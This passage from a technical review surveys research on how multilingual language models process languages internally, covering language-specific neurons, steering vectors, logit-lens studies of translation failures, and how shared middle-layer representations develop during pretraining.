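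When the prompt named German or Japanese, fixing the activations of another language's neurons usually had little effect on which language Llama 2 wrote in. The exception was a request for Japanese, where fixing the Chinese neurons made it write Chinese 96% of the time. These neurons can therefore influence the output language when the prompt doesn't specify one, but an explicit instruction usually overrides them.

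### Attempts to improve weaker languages

If language-specific neurons are central to how a model handles a language, strengthening them might improve its performance in that language. Mondal and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo by training each model on a task in English and evaluating it in other languages. One task was XQuAD, and the other was XNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

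They selected neurons with LAPE and with their own rule, Activation Probability 90p, which favours neurons whose values often exceed a high threshold. This second rule scores neurons in one language at a time, so it can select neurons that are strongly active in every language. The two rules selected largely different neurons.

In the first experiment, the team fixed the neurons for the test language either at zero or at a value taken from Wikipedia text in that language. The table shows accuracy on XNLI and the percentage of exactly correct answers on XQuAD for LAPE neurons.

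| Test | Language | Unchanged | Mean | 90th percentile | Zero | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, Llama 3.1 | Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 79.8 | 77.7 |
| | Hindi | 75.0 | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 75.1 |
| | Urdu | 70.0 | 70.4 | 69.3 | 68.5 | 68.7 |
| XQuAD, Llama 3.1 | Vietnamese | 41 | 40 | 31 | 32 | 10 |
| | Hindi | 38 | 40 | 36 | 23 | 37 |
| | Chinese | 56 | 10 | 3 | 33 | 33 |
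| XQuAD, Mistral Nemo | Vietnamese | 39 | 42 | 40 | 13 | 11 |
| | Hindi | 38 | 35 | 37 | 22 | 36 |
| | Chinese | 47 | 24 | 0 | 14 | 24 |

No setting helped consistently. The largest gain on XNLI across both rules and both models was 0.6 points. On XQuAD, the second rule gave the best result, raising Llama's Chinese score from 56 to 61, but the same change applied to LAPE neurons lowered it to 10. Mondal and colleagues conclude that the neurons also contribute to solving the task, so overwriting them destroys information the model needs.

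They also argue that zero is not a true "off" state, because setting neurons to zero made the models worse at predicting text without a similar loss on the tasks. Their results only partly support this. Setting neurons to zero had little effect on XNLI, but doing so with LAPE neurons lowered every XQuAD score, often by a lot.

Their activation statistics are better evidence. In Llama 3.1, the average activation is about −0.26 and zero lies between the 75th and 90th percentiles, so setting a typical neuron to zero usually raises its value. However, LAPE picks neurons that are active unusually often in their own language, so setting those to zero is more likely to lower their values. The 10th percentile isn't a cleaner "off" state either, because a neuron at a negative value still writes to the residual stream, while a neuron at zero adds nothing.

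In the second experiment, Mondal and colleagues fine-tuned the neurons with LoRA, a method that trains a small correction to each weight matrix. They masked the correction so that only the chosen neurons' weights could change. On XNLI, Llama 3.1's accuracy in each language varied by no more than 0.2 points whether they trained the English neurons, the test language's neurons, both or a random set. None of these runs was more accurate than the model without this extra tuning.

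### Why tuning helped in one study and not in the other

Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, had improved Mistral's scores in several languages by training only the neurons that PLND selected. The two studies differ in at least four ways, beginning with how they chose their neurons.

| Selection rule | What it measures | Compares languages? | Covers attention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLND | how much a block's output changes without the neuron | no | yes |
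| LAPE | how often the neuron is active | yes | no |
| Average precision | how well the neuron's mean value singles out a language | yes | yes |
| Activation Probability 90p | how often the neuron's value is high | no | no |

LAPE filters out neurons that matter for every language, but PLND keeps them. At least some of the gains from tuning PLND neurons probably came from these shared neurons, since English scores also rose.

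After Mondal's team reported its negative result, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) also studied shared neurons, in *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages*. They selected neurons by activation frequency and found that those shared by two languages were mainly in the middle and final layers. They used the overlap to choose a third language to name in the prompt as a bridge, which improved word translation and reading comprehension. Because these gains came from changing the prompt, they don't show that training shared neurons would help.

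The two experiments also treated attention differently. Mondal and colleagues trained the attention layers in every run, including the one with random neurons. They suggest that attention may have learned everything the task required, leaving nothing for the selected neurons to add. In the PLND experiment, the selection included attention, so attention could have contributed to the gain.

The training text probably matters most. Zhao and colleagues used ordinary text in the language they wanted to improve, while Mondal and colleagues used English examples of the task. LAPE selects Hindi neurons partly because they are rarely active on English, so English examples provide little signal for training them. Mondal and colleagues therefore tested whether Hindi neurons can carry a skill over from English, not whether training them on Hindi would improve the model's Hindi.

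The tasks also differed. Zhao and colleagues tested question answering, mathematics and summarisation, while the fine-tuning results from Mondal's team are for XNLI, which only requires choosing one of three labels. The two findings are therefore compatible. To find out which difference matters, researchers could train LAPE neurons on Hindi text with the attention layers frozen, and compare them with randomly chosen neurons trained on the same text.

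### Neurons that move a representation

The rules so far select neurons that respond to a language. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) instead looked for neurons that move a sentence's vector into or out of the shared space. They studied Japanese, Dutch, Korean and Italian in Llama 3 8B, Mistral-7B and Aya Expanse 8B, each with 32 layers.

For each layer, they calculated a centroid $C$, the average vector of many sentences. Let $u_k$ be the vector at the last token of sentence $k$ just before the feed-forward block. Neuron $i$ adds $\alpha_{i,k} v_i$ to it, where $\alpha_{i,k}$ is the neuron's activation and $v_i$ is the direction it writes. Using cosine similarity, the neuron's score is

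$$\text{Score}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big[\cos\left(u_k + \alpha_{i,k} v_i,\ C\right) - \cos\left(u_k,\ C\right)\Big]$$

A positive score means the neuron, acting alone, moves the vector closer to the centroid $C$. For Type 1 neurons, which move the vector into the shared space, $C$ is the average over English sentences and their translations. For Type 2 neurons, which move it out, $C$ is the average for the output language. The researchers looked for Type 1 neurons only in layers 1 to 20 and for Type 2 neurons only in layers 21 to 32, so the method partly determines the order of the two groups. They selected 1,000 of each type per language, about 0.2% of all neurons.

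The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. The first two rows give the share of variation in the neurons' activity explained by whether a sentence is in the language. The remaining rows use MKQA, a set of factual questions, and include only questions on which the model originally scored above 0.5.

| | Japanese | Dutch | Korean | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language specificity, Type 1 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
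| Language specificity, Type 2 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| MKQA score (F1), all neurons on | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Change with Type 1 off | −0.15 | −0.41 | −0.06 | −0.49 |
| Change with random neurons off | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.04 |

Most Type 1 neurons are not specific to a language. Tezuka and Inoue attribute this to vectors from every language moving toward the same region, which lets the same neurons move many of them. The Type 1 sets for Dutch and Italian had a Jaccard index of 0.75, compared with 0.51 for their Type 2 sets, which move vectors to two different regions. Japanese may be an exception, with neurons of its own, because its vectors start far from the English ones and must move farther.

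Tezuka and Inoue called Type 1 neurons critical for reasoning because of the losses on MKQA and similar ones on a broader reasoning test. But the pattern across languages is the opposite of what their hypothesis predicts. Dutch and Italian lost the most, although they start close to English and should need the least help to reach the shared space, while Korean lost the least despite starting much further away. Differences in how the F1 score treats each language may explain some of this.

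Another explanation is that many Type 1 neurons do something more general. The average of English and Japanese vectors contains what all text has in common at that layer, so a neuron that is active on everything could score highly without converting anything. In Llama 3 8B, switching off the Japanese Type 1 neurons left the average Japanese vector at layer 20 with a cosine similarity of −0.02 to its normal value, and the model wrote gibberish in all four languages. The similarity was 0.88 in Mistral and 0.89 in Aya, which kept writing more or less coherently. The collapse in Llama looks more like general damage than the loss of an input stage. Running the same test on English questions would help distinguish the two, because a model that has lost only the ability to convert other languages into an English-centred space should still answer them.

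Type 2 neurons behave more like a separate stage. With these switched off, Llama 3 8B produced a lot of gibberish, but it also gave some coherent, relevant answers in the wrong language. Aya and Mistral sometimes did the same. The new language was usually a related one, such as English in place of Italian or Chinese in place of Japanese. These observations come from the researchers' own reading of 50 texts per language, using machine translation for languages they didn't know.

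### Neurons or directions

Language-specific neurons mark the output stage more clearly than the other two stages. Late neurons tied to the output language appear in every model described here and under all three selection rules (LAPE, average precision and the transfer score). The early group varies with the model and the selection rule, and most of the Type 1 neurons, which should convert the input, are not specific to one language.

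Even for the output stage, the selected neurons needn't be the whole mechanism. If each neuron $i$ in a set $S$ writes along a direction $v_i$, changing its activation from $\alpha_i$ to a fixed value $\bar{\alpha}_i$ changes the residual stream by

$$\Delta h = \sum_{i \in S} \left(\bar{\alpha}_i - \alpha_i\right) v_i$$

When Kojima and colleagues made XGLM write German by intervening on 2,000 neurons, the effect was much like adding a steering vector, except that neurons in several layers contributed to it. The intervention may have worked because of the neurons' combined direction, not because those neurons are special. Other neurons or attention heads could produce the same direction. Qian and Scherrer switched Gemma to English with one averaged direction, and Lasnier and colleagues stopped the model from translating into the right language by disabling attention heads. Control of the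 output language therefore seems to be spread over many components whose outputs point in similar directions.

The shortage of language-specific neurons in the middle layers is also only weak evidence for a language-free stage there. Neurons that are each active in many languages can still encode the language in their combined pattern of activity, which is probably why probes can identify the language in layers where LAPE finds almost no language-specific neurons.

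## Whether errors in other languages come from a failed translation stage

The staged account predicts that when a model gets the Swahili tennis-ball problem wrong, it has misread the question, miscalculated, or reached eleven and then failed to express it in Swahili. Researchers should be able to tell these cases apart, and repairing the failed stage should correct the answer. If a model fails only at the last stage, developers can improve its late layers or translate its English output with another system, but these repairs won't help if it misread the question.

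### Translating single words

Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, proposed that models often identify the right concept but fail to convert it into the output language, especially when they were trained on little text in that language. They tested this on word translation, where solving the task only means identifying the concept. They used Google Translate to translate 400 English words into 35 other languages. Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then translated the words from Spanish, Hindi or Telugu into 36 target languages.

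To see whether a model had found the concept, the team decoded its later layers with the logit lens. The concept counted as found if any layer before the last gave a correct word in any language except the source language. For example, when a model had to translate the Spanish "lento" (slow) into Uzbek, one layer gave the Vietnamese "chậm", which also means "slow". For a source word $x$, the translation loss is

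$$TL(x) = \max_{i<L} M'(O(l_i)) - M(O(l_L))$$

Here $O(l_i)$ is the text decoded from layer $i$, and $L$ is the last layer. $M'$ is 1 if that text expresses the concept in any language but the source, and $M$ is 1 if the final output is correct in the target language. The share of failures due to conversion is the sum of the losses divided by the number of wrong final answers. The rest count as solving failures, including those where the model misunderstood the source word.

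The following invented numbers show how the division works for 100 words, assuming that the model found the concept whenever its final answer was right.

| Illustrative case | Concept found | Final answer right | Solving failures | Conversion failures | Conversion's share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced target | 85 | 70 | 15 | 15 | 50% |
| Poorly resourced target | 80 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 75% |
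| Poorly understood source | 25 | 5 | 75 | 20 | 21% |

In the last case, conversion causes only a fifth of the failures, although it fails for 20 of the 25 concepts the model found. Each stage's share of the failures shows which stage causes the most, but not how reliable each stage is.

In the experiment, conversion caused more than half of the failures for 65% of language pairs in Aya and 78% in Llama. The average share depended on the source language:

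| Source language | Aya-23-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 71.6% | 68.0% |
| Hindi | 59.6% | 58.2% |
| Telugu | 17.5% | 52.1% |

Aya found the concept for 84.6% of the Spanish words but only 25.3% of the Telugu ones, so most of its Telugu failures came before conversion. When it translated from Telugu into Cebuano, it failed to find the concept for 74% of the words and converted almost none of the others.

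Failed conversion caused 82.3% of failures when Aya translated from Spanish into Catalan, and 91.1% when Llama translated from Spanish into Marathi. Its share was smaller for well-resourced targets such as German, Italian and Portuguese, but often still more than half. Except when English was the target or Telugu the source, it caused more than half of Aya's failures in every pair, including those into German. On four pairs, Llama-3.1-70B found the concept about as often as the 8B model but converted it more successfully, so conversion's share of failures fell, though it remained high.

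The scoring probably exaggerates conversion failures in the languages with the least data. A final answer had to match a list of accepted words in the target language, and these lists average 9.8 words per concept for German, 1.7 for Swahili, 1.4 for Catalan and 1 for Amharic. A good Swahili synonym missing from the list counts as an error, usually a conversion error, because the concept itself could match a word in any of 35 languages at any of several layers. With so many chances to match, some concepts will also match by accident and count as found. These scoring problems are unlikely to explain the whole difference between German and Marathi, but they make the exact shares unreliable.

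The stages also don't look fully independent. Aya identified the concept 32.9 percentage points more often when translating Spanish into English than when translating Spanish into Amharic. If the model identified the concept before the target language mattered, those rates should be about equal. Bafna and colleagues conclude that the target language affects solving to some extent. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because a model about to write English has more layers in which a correct English word can appear.

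### Facts that a model recalls in English

In factual recall, most errors seem to arise before conversion. Lu and colleagues examined the 1,877 non-English prompts, out of 2,385, that Llama-3.2-3B answered wrongly. In 21.7% of these cases, the correct English answer ranked first under the lens at layer 21, so they attributed the error to conversion. They attributed the other 78.3%, where it did not rank first, to recall.

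That split depends heavily on the layer chosen, with 12% of the errors attributed to conversion at layer 20, 22% at layer 21 and 51% at layer 26. Layer 21 is a reasonable choice because the English answer usually ranks first there when the model succeeds, but nothing shows that recall ends there. The matching rule is also lenient because it accepts any token that appears inside the English answer, even a short fragment.

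The recall errors include facts that the model gets wrong in English too. On the test portion of the data, it answered only 61.3% of the English prompts correctly, so some of the 78.3% has nothing to do with language. In 123 of the 508 correct non-English answers, the correct English answer did not rank first at layer 21, so the model can evidently reach the right answer without a visible English one there.

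Lu and colleagues then tried to repair each stage with a steering vector. They built the translation vector after observing that the model answered only 21.3% of the factual prompts correctly but could translate 56.1% of the answers when asked to do so directly. Feed-forward blocks in layers 22 to 27 contributed heavily to both tasks, but the cosine similarity between their activations in the two tasks averaged only 0.5. The team therefore subtracted the average residual stream for recall prompts from the average for translation prompts, and added the difference at layer 21 to the last token of a factual prompt. With this vector added, when the model had the correct English answer, its final answer was correct 67.7% of the time, up from 39.6%.

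The recall vector acts much earlier. At layer 16, an English word for the relation in the question, such as "religion", ranked first on 43.3% of English prompts but only 32.7% of prompts in other languages. To strengthen this step, the team averaged the model's last-token vectors over prompts that each began with five solved examples. They then doubled this average and added it at layer 3 on prompts without examples. They used the same two vectors for every language and type of fact.

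| Accuracy on the test set (%) | No vector | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.4 | 24.7 | 36.3 | 41.8 |
| Japanese | 6.5 | 19.5 | 31.5 | 33.9 |
| Korean | 10.5 | 24.2 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| French | 46.4 | 47.2 | 46.0 | 48.4 |
| Spanish | 36.2 | 41.2 | 54.0 | 52.8 |
| All five | 20.1 | 31.5 | 39.4 | 41.2 |
| English | 61.3 | 58.9 | 72.2 | 63.7 |

These gains are large for such simple interventions, but they are hard to reconcile with two separate stages. If each vector repaired only its own stage, using both should gain at least as much as the two separate gains combined. One vector would correct answers that fail only in recall, the other would correct answers that fail only in conversion, and together they could also correct answers that fail in both. The separate gains were 11.4 and 19.3 points, which sum to 30.7. Together the vectors gained 21.2,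 even though the team searched again for the best layers for the combination. Either the vectors interfere with each other, or they correct many of the same errors.

The recall vector also raised English accuracy by 10.9 points, so it does more than help other languages reach an English store of facts. Its main effect may be to indicate the kind of task. The Chinese prompt for "The official language of Canada is" (加拿大的官方语言是) could also begin a question ending in 什么 ("what"). Lu and colleagues mention that before they added the translation vector, the lens often ranked a seemingly nonsensical token first, such as "WHAT". If the model was about to complete the question, it had interpreted the words correctly and might well have been able to recall the fact. That would help explain why accuracy started at 2.4% and why a vector made from solved examples raised it so much. Putting five solved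 examples in the prompt worked better than the vectors.

### Right in English, wrong in Chinese

Wang and colleagues studied facts that a model gets right in English but wrong in another language, which excludes facts it doesn't know at all. They tested Llama 2 7B in 12 languages and BLOOM-560M in 7, using 2,619 facts. When they asked Llama 2 for the capital of Canada in Chinese, the lens showed "Ottawa" in the middle layers, but the model answered 多伦多 (Toronto). On average, the correct answer rose in the ranking through the middle layers even when the final answer was wrong, and the wrong answer overtook it only near the end. They concluded that these errors arise mainly in the transition to the target language.

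But a faulty translation stage would not normally turn "Ottawa" into "Toronto", though it might misspell the name or leave it in English. The late layers may be doing some recall of their own, perhaps because Toronto is more prominent in Chinese text about Canada. The average rankings are compatible with this too, because they show that the correct answer became more likely, but not how often it ranked first before the model answered wrongly.

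Wang and colleagues tried to avoid these errors by replacing the last few layers with a linear map for each language:

$$h_N \approx \beta W h_n + b$$

They estimated $W$ and $b$ from facts the model answered correctly and used $\beta$ as an adjustable scale. The map starts from layer 30 of 32 in Llama 2 and layer 21 of 24 in BLOOM. It raised average accuracy from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM.

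English also improved, by 3.7 points in Llama 2 and 11.4 in BLOOM, compared with average gains of 4.7 and 7.9 points in the other languages. An English answer needs no conversion out of English, so most of the benefit probably comes from something else, such as removing late computation that disturbs an answer in any language. The map also begins two layers after the team saw the language transition start, so it bypasses only part of the supposed conversion stage.

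### Separate knowledge for separate languages

A model could also fail in Swahili without a translation error. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025) argue in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* that models process a question partly in a subspace specific to the question's language, where they have less access to what they learned from other languages. On this account, the model may fail because it never retrieved the correct answer, not because it mistranslated one from English.

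The researchers tested Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion. The models answered multiple-choice questions from Belebele and from multilingual versions of MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. At every fourth layer, the researchers compared the lens probabilities of the answer options in the question's language and in English. In the middle layers of the smaller models, the English versions were more probable. In Gemma 2 27B, the versions in the question's language were more probable from layer 22 onwards.

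Models that lean towards the question's language should share less knowledge with other languages. Lim and colleagues measured sharing as

$$\text{tr}^+(l_1, l_2) = \frac{|F_{l_1} \cap F_{l_2}|}{|F_{l_1}|}$$

where $F_l$ is the set of questions answered correctly in language $l$. If a model gets 80 questions right in English and 48 of those right in Swahili, the transfer from English to Swahili is 0.6. However, a model that is right on 60% of Swahili questions would also score about 0.6 if its Swahili and English knowledge were completely unrelated. The measure therefore partly repeats accuracy.

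Across languages, a stronger lean towards the question's language generally went with lower accuracy and less transfer. The evidence is mixed for the larger models, which should show the effect most clearly if separate subspaces were the main problem. On Belebele, the correlation between this lean and transfer was −0.5 in Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.0 in the 32B model. On the HellaSwag questions, which cover only ten languages, it was still −0.9 in the 32B model. The researchers suggest that large models may store enough knowledge in each language to lose less by keeping the languages apart. Steering towards English also helped small models more than large ones.

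The lens comparison may also be skewed by copying. The prompts list the answer options in the question's language but not in English, so a model can raise the probability of the options in the question's language just by copying them. If larger models copy better, they will seem to work more in the question's language. This could explain why the result contrasts with Anthropic's finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more features between languages than a smaller model does.

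Even so, separate knowledge in each language, instead of a failed translation stage, could plausibly explain many of the errors described above. It would explain why the correct English answer is missing in most of the wrong answers that Lu and colleagues examined, and why a Chinese question about Canada can produce the answer "Toronto".

### A correct word that the model may not use

All these divisions depend on the lens, which gives only correlational evidence. A correct English word followed by a wrong Chinese answer could mean that conversion failed, or that the model had two competing answers and the lens happened to rank the right one first. If the lens misses an answer that the model has, a conversion failure will look like a solving failure.

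Activation patching could separate these cases. A researcher could take the middle-layer vector from the failed question about Canada and patch it into a prompt that asks for a translation into Chinese. If the model then wrote 渥太华 (Ottawa), the vector contained a usable answer and the error arose in the later layers. If it wrote 多伦多 (Toronto), the error was already in the vector. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues ran this test.

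Qian and Scherrer's patching experiment on Belebele comes close to testing this. Inserting a vector from the successful run corrected most of Gemma's wrong answers, so the later layers could evidently use the right answer once they received it. On that task at least, most of the errors seem to arise before the late layers, although answering with a letter requires almost no conversion into the output language.

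### Sentences and longer problems

Translating a single word involves one concept and one answer, but a sentence contains many concepts, which the model converts at different depths. In one of the few examples that Bafna and colleagues include, a model translated the French for "I mean, I'm already nervous enough as it is" into Chinese. The output at layer 27 of 32 was "我mean是我我already cukup nervous了", a mixture of Chinese, English and the Indonesian word for "enough". By layer 29, only "already" was still in English. An error in one word can also affect the model's choice of the next. Converting a whole sentence therefore isn't a single event that succeeds or fails, and the team doesn't claim that its results extend to sentences.

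When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can test it by intervening on the written text instead of reading the layers. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* They began the model's reasoning with a reference English translation of the question to remove errors of understanding. They took the answer from the reasoning itself to remove errors in writing the reply. They averaged the effect of each intervention with and without the other, and attributed the remaining gap between languages to reasoning.

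On the easier mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B solved 96.5% in English and 29.3% in Swahili, a gap of 67.2 points. The Swahili score was 88.0% with the translation, 31.7% with the answer taken from the reasoning, and 90.1% with both. The contribution of understanding is therefore

$$\phi_U = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(88.0 - 29.3) + (90.1 - 31.7)\right] \approx 58.6$$

By this calculation, understanding accounts for 87% of the gap and writing the reply for 3%, which leaves about 10% for reasoning. For German, where the gap is only 8.5 points, understanding accounts for 22% and reasoning for nearly all the rest.

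This is almost the reverse of what Bafna and colleagues found for poorly resourced target languages, and the tasks explain much of the difference. In word translation, the whole answer is a word in the target language, while a mathematics problem has a long question and a numerical answer, so most of the difficulty in each task falls in a different stage. Besides correcting misunderstandings, the English translation may help the model reason about questions it had already understood in Swahili. The result is still strong evidence that conversion is not the main problem in this kind of task.

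Reasoning in English can itself cause errors when a question is in another language. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) describes a problem in which someone sends two letters to each of several people. When the model reasoned in English, it took this to mean two letters in total and got the answer wrong. It answered correctly when it reasoned in the language of the question, so the error came from translating into English rather than from an inability to understand the question.

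More recent evidence suggests that errors arise at more than one stage. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) uses school mathematics problems whose solutions list each calculation. For the tennis-ball problem, a model that writes 5 + 6 has found the right numbers, and one that adds "= 11" has also calculated correctly. The study measured how strongly the amount of training data in a language predicts success at each step. An increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of using the right numbers by about 1.4, of correct intermediate results by 1.6, and of a correct final answer by 2.2. If models only had trouble reading the question, the effect shouldn't keep growing from step to step. But some of the growth at the last step may reflect formatting, since models put their answer in the requested box 94.5% of the time in German but only 77.1% in Marathi.

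## How the stages form during pretraining

If the stages are distinct parts of a network, they might also develop separately. A model could first learn to read several languages, then to relate their meanings, and finally to answer in the right language. To follow this process, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, trained a model and saved 200 copies of it, called checkpoints, during training.

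### A model that copies before it translates

The model has 1.7 billion parameters and 24 layers, numbered 0 to 23. It was trained on 37 billion tokens, half of them English and the rest split evenly among French, German, Indonesian, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. The team did not deliberately add translated text, but the data contained some by chance. They estimate that between 0.24% and 1.61% of sentences had a match in the other language, depending on the language pair.

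They tested each checkpoint by having it translate 100 words in all 72 directions, with five example translations in every prompt. The final model translated 32.1% correctly. EuroLLM-1.7B, a model of similar size trained on about 100 times as much text, scored 61.1%.

Early in training, the model mostly copied words from its prompt. At first it tended to repeat an answer from one of the examples, and it did this in a third of its outputs at 6.7 billion tokens. After 7.5 billion tokens, it more often repeated the word it was supposed to translate. At their peak, the two kinds of copying made up 56% of outputs. Sometimes the model copied only the start of a word. For example, when asked to translate the German word "irrtümlich" ("mistaken") into French, it wrote "irréparable".

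After 9.5 billion tokens of training, the model could repeat a word on request 94% of the time. In each of six European languages, it preferred the grammatical sentence of a pair more than 90% of the time. It did not translate words that share no tokens with their translations until about 11 billion tokens. The model therefore learned a good deal about each language before it could translate such words.

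Much of the copying depends on the first layers. Doubling certain attention weights in layers 0 to 2 made the final model copy almost three times as often. Halving them cut exact copies of the source word from 2,203 to 964 out of 7,200 and lowered translation accuracy by less than four points.

### Combining layers from different checkpoints

To find out when each part of the network became useful, Körner and colleagues divided it into a bottom block (layers 0 to 9), a middle block (10 to 15) and a top block (16 to 23). They then took some blocks from the final model and the rest from an earlier checkpoint of the same training run, and tested the combined model without further training. Other researchers had already used this kind of layer swapping to combine fine-tuned models.

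| Blocks from the final model | Blocks from an earlier checkpoint | Word translation |
|---|---|---|
| bottom and top | middle | 90% of final accuracy with a middle block from 18.8 billion tokens, 98% with one from 25 billion |
| bottom and middle | top | about the same as the row above in the first half of training, slightly worse afterwards |
| bottom | middle and top | some improvement over the unmodified checkpoint |
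| middle | bottom and top | no improvement |

Replacing a checkpoint's bottom and top blocks with those from the final model helped consistently only after about 10 billion tokens, so the middle block was a bottleneck until then. After that point, the replacement raised accuracy over the unmodified checkpoints by up to 30% of the final accuracy, or about 10 percentage points. By 18.8 billion tokens, halfway through training, the middle block was nearly good enough for the final model, and the layers around it accounted for most of the remaining shortfall. In the second half, a top block from an earlier checkpoint did slightly more harm than a middle block from an earlier checkpoint.

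Körner and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms for translating without shared tokens had largely formed by the halfway point, before this was visible in the model's output. The delay was limited, though. If the combined model had reached 90% of the final accuracy and the gain never exceeded 30%, the unmodified checkpoint must have been at 60% or more.

A finished bottom block helped in every combination, so the bottom layers were still improving late in training, while the middle block had almost stopped. The results don't show one block maturing after another, and the researchers infer that the bottom and middle blocks develop at the same time. They also find the three stages less distinct than earlier work did. Under the logit lens, words in the nine languages separate only in the top block, and no comparable change marks the boundary between the bottom and middle blocks.

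The blocks also don't have separate functions. With a middle block from early in training between fully trained outer blocks, the model went through a phase of even more copying than the original model had. That phase disappeared when the bottom and middle blocks were both fully trained. Suppressing unwanted copies therefore seems to require the bottom and middle blocks together.

The timings are uncertain for two reasons. A block from early in training may fail in the final model because the network has since changed how it represents words, even if the block worked well with the layers it trained with. The blocks also differ in size. Replacing the middle block with an old one changes 6 of the 24 layers, whereas keeping only the finished middle block leaves 18 old layers. Replacing six layers at other depths with older ones would show whether the middle matures especially early or whether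 the final model tolerates any six older layers about as well.

### Alignment in BLOOM and EuroLLM

Zeng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Converging to a Lingua Franca*, followed a larger model, BLOOM-7b1, through its published checkpoints. They gave it 100 Bible verses in nine languages and recorded the activity of its feed-forward neurons. Writing $S_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity between the activity for texts $i$ and $j$, they measured alignment as

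$$\text{SADS} = \text{mean}(S_{ij} \mid \text{same verse}) - \text{mean}(S_{ij} \mid \text{different verses})$$

where the two texts are always in different languages. A second score compares only different verses, and subtracts their similarity across languages from their similarity within a language. It is high when activity depends strongly on the language.

As training went on, alignment rose and the language score fell. Fewer neurons stood out for one language, and those that did became more concentrated in the first layers. In the final model, the middle layers had the highest alignment and the lowest language scores. But Zeng and colleagues pooled all layers when they tracked the two scores over training, so their curves can't show whether the middle layers aligned first or the whole network changed together.

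Similar activity is also only correlational evidence. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) repeated Dumas and colleagues' test with averaged vectors on 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B. From early in training, the model produced the patched-in noun at least about as often as it translated that noun correctly without a patch, for most language pairs.

Körner and colleagues also tried vectors from prompts in which the model only had to repeat an English word. If the model had developed English concepts first and shared ones later, these vectors should have clearly outperformed the averaged vectors early in training. They did when the output was English, but they were no better when it was Chinese or Russian. The researchers infer that language-specific concepts don't develop long before shared ones.

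At its early checkpoints, EuroLLM also tended to copy words instead of translating them. But its first checkpoint comes after about 48 billion tokens, more than the model with 200 checkpoints was trained on in total, so the checkpoints could have missed an earlier phase with separate concepts for each language. In OLMo-2 7B, which was trained almost entirely on English text, the averaged vectors worked less well than English ones, especially at the start, and improved during training. How early a model shares concepts across languages therefore seems to depend on how much non-English text it has been trained on.

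The EuroLLM study found another reason why averaging helps. The French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and EuroLLM sometimes chose "avocado" when the correct answer was "attorney". Averaging over languages that use different words for the two meanings shifted its answer to "attorney". Part of the benefit may therefore come from resolving ambiguous words rather than from improving the concept itself.

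### Different language mixes

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* compares finished models instead of checkpoints, but controls their training data. The researchers trained 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, varying the share of English from 90% to 20%, and trained another model without English. They analyzed the models with cross-layer transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders, except that their features reproduce the outputs of feed-forward blocks and can contribute to several later layers. They used an entropy score much like LAPE to measure how evenly each feature's activity was spread across the languages.

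In every mix, features in the middle layers were active across the most languages, while features in the early and late layers were more language-specific. The model without English showed the same pattern, peaking at layers 5 and 6. Middle layers that are shared across languages can therefore form without a dominant language.

The evidence does not fully support the team's claim that this profile is an architectural property. In a model with only four layers, all layers had similar scores. But that model was also trained on simpler text, translated children's stories, so either its depth or its data could explain the difference.

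When a multilingual model was trained further on Arabic, Chinese or German, its features changed most in the last layers and stayed almost the same in layer 0. This suggests that a model can improve in one language mainly by adjusting its last layers. It doesn't show that those layers also form separately during initial pretraining, because this model already had shared middle layers when the extra training began.

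### Why similarity could peak in the middle

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, offer an explanation that involves no translation. They assume that text has a hidden hierarchy, with abstract choices at the top, such as that Roger owns some balls, and the words and word order of a particular language at the bottom. Two languages share the rules for the upper levels but differ in the rules for the lower ones.

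They built artificial languages of this kind. Every sentence starts from one symbol, and each production rule replaces a symbol $a$ with a fixed number of symbols one level down:

$$a \to (b_1, \ldots, b_s)$$

In the main experiments, $s$ is 2 and there are four levels of rules, so a sentence has 16 tokens. A sentence and its translation share the upper levels of the tree, but each language expands the lower levels with its own rules and symbols.

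The best possible way to predict the next token in such languages is an algorithm called belief propagation. It first works upwards, using the tokens so far to estimate which higher-level symbols produced them, and then works downwards from those estimates to the next token. The table shows the steps when the two lowest sets of rules differ between the languages. Tokens are at level 0.

| Step | What the algorithm estimates | Shared by both languages? |
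|---|---|---|
| 1 | level 1, from the tokens read | no |
| 2 | level 2, from the tokens read | yes |
| 3 | level 3, from the tokens read | yes |
| 4 | level 3, for the next token | yes |
| 5 | level 2, for the next token | yes |
| 6 | level 1, for the next token | no |
| 7 | the next token | no |

If a network performs these steps in successive layers, its vectors for a sentence and its translation will be most similar in the middle. They won't become identical, because the network has to keep its lower-level estimates for the way down. On the way up, the vector after step $k$ is

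$$h^{(k)} = u^{(1)} \oplus u^{(2)} \oplus \cdots \oplus u^{(k)}$$

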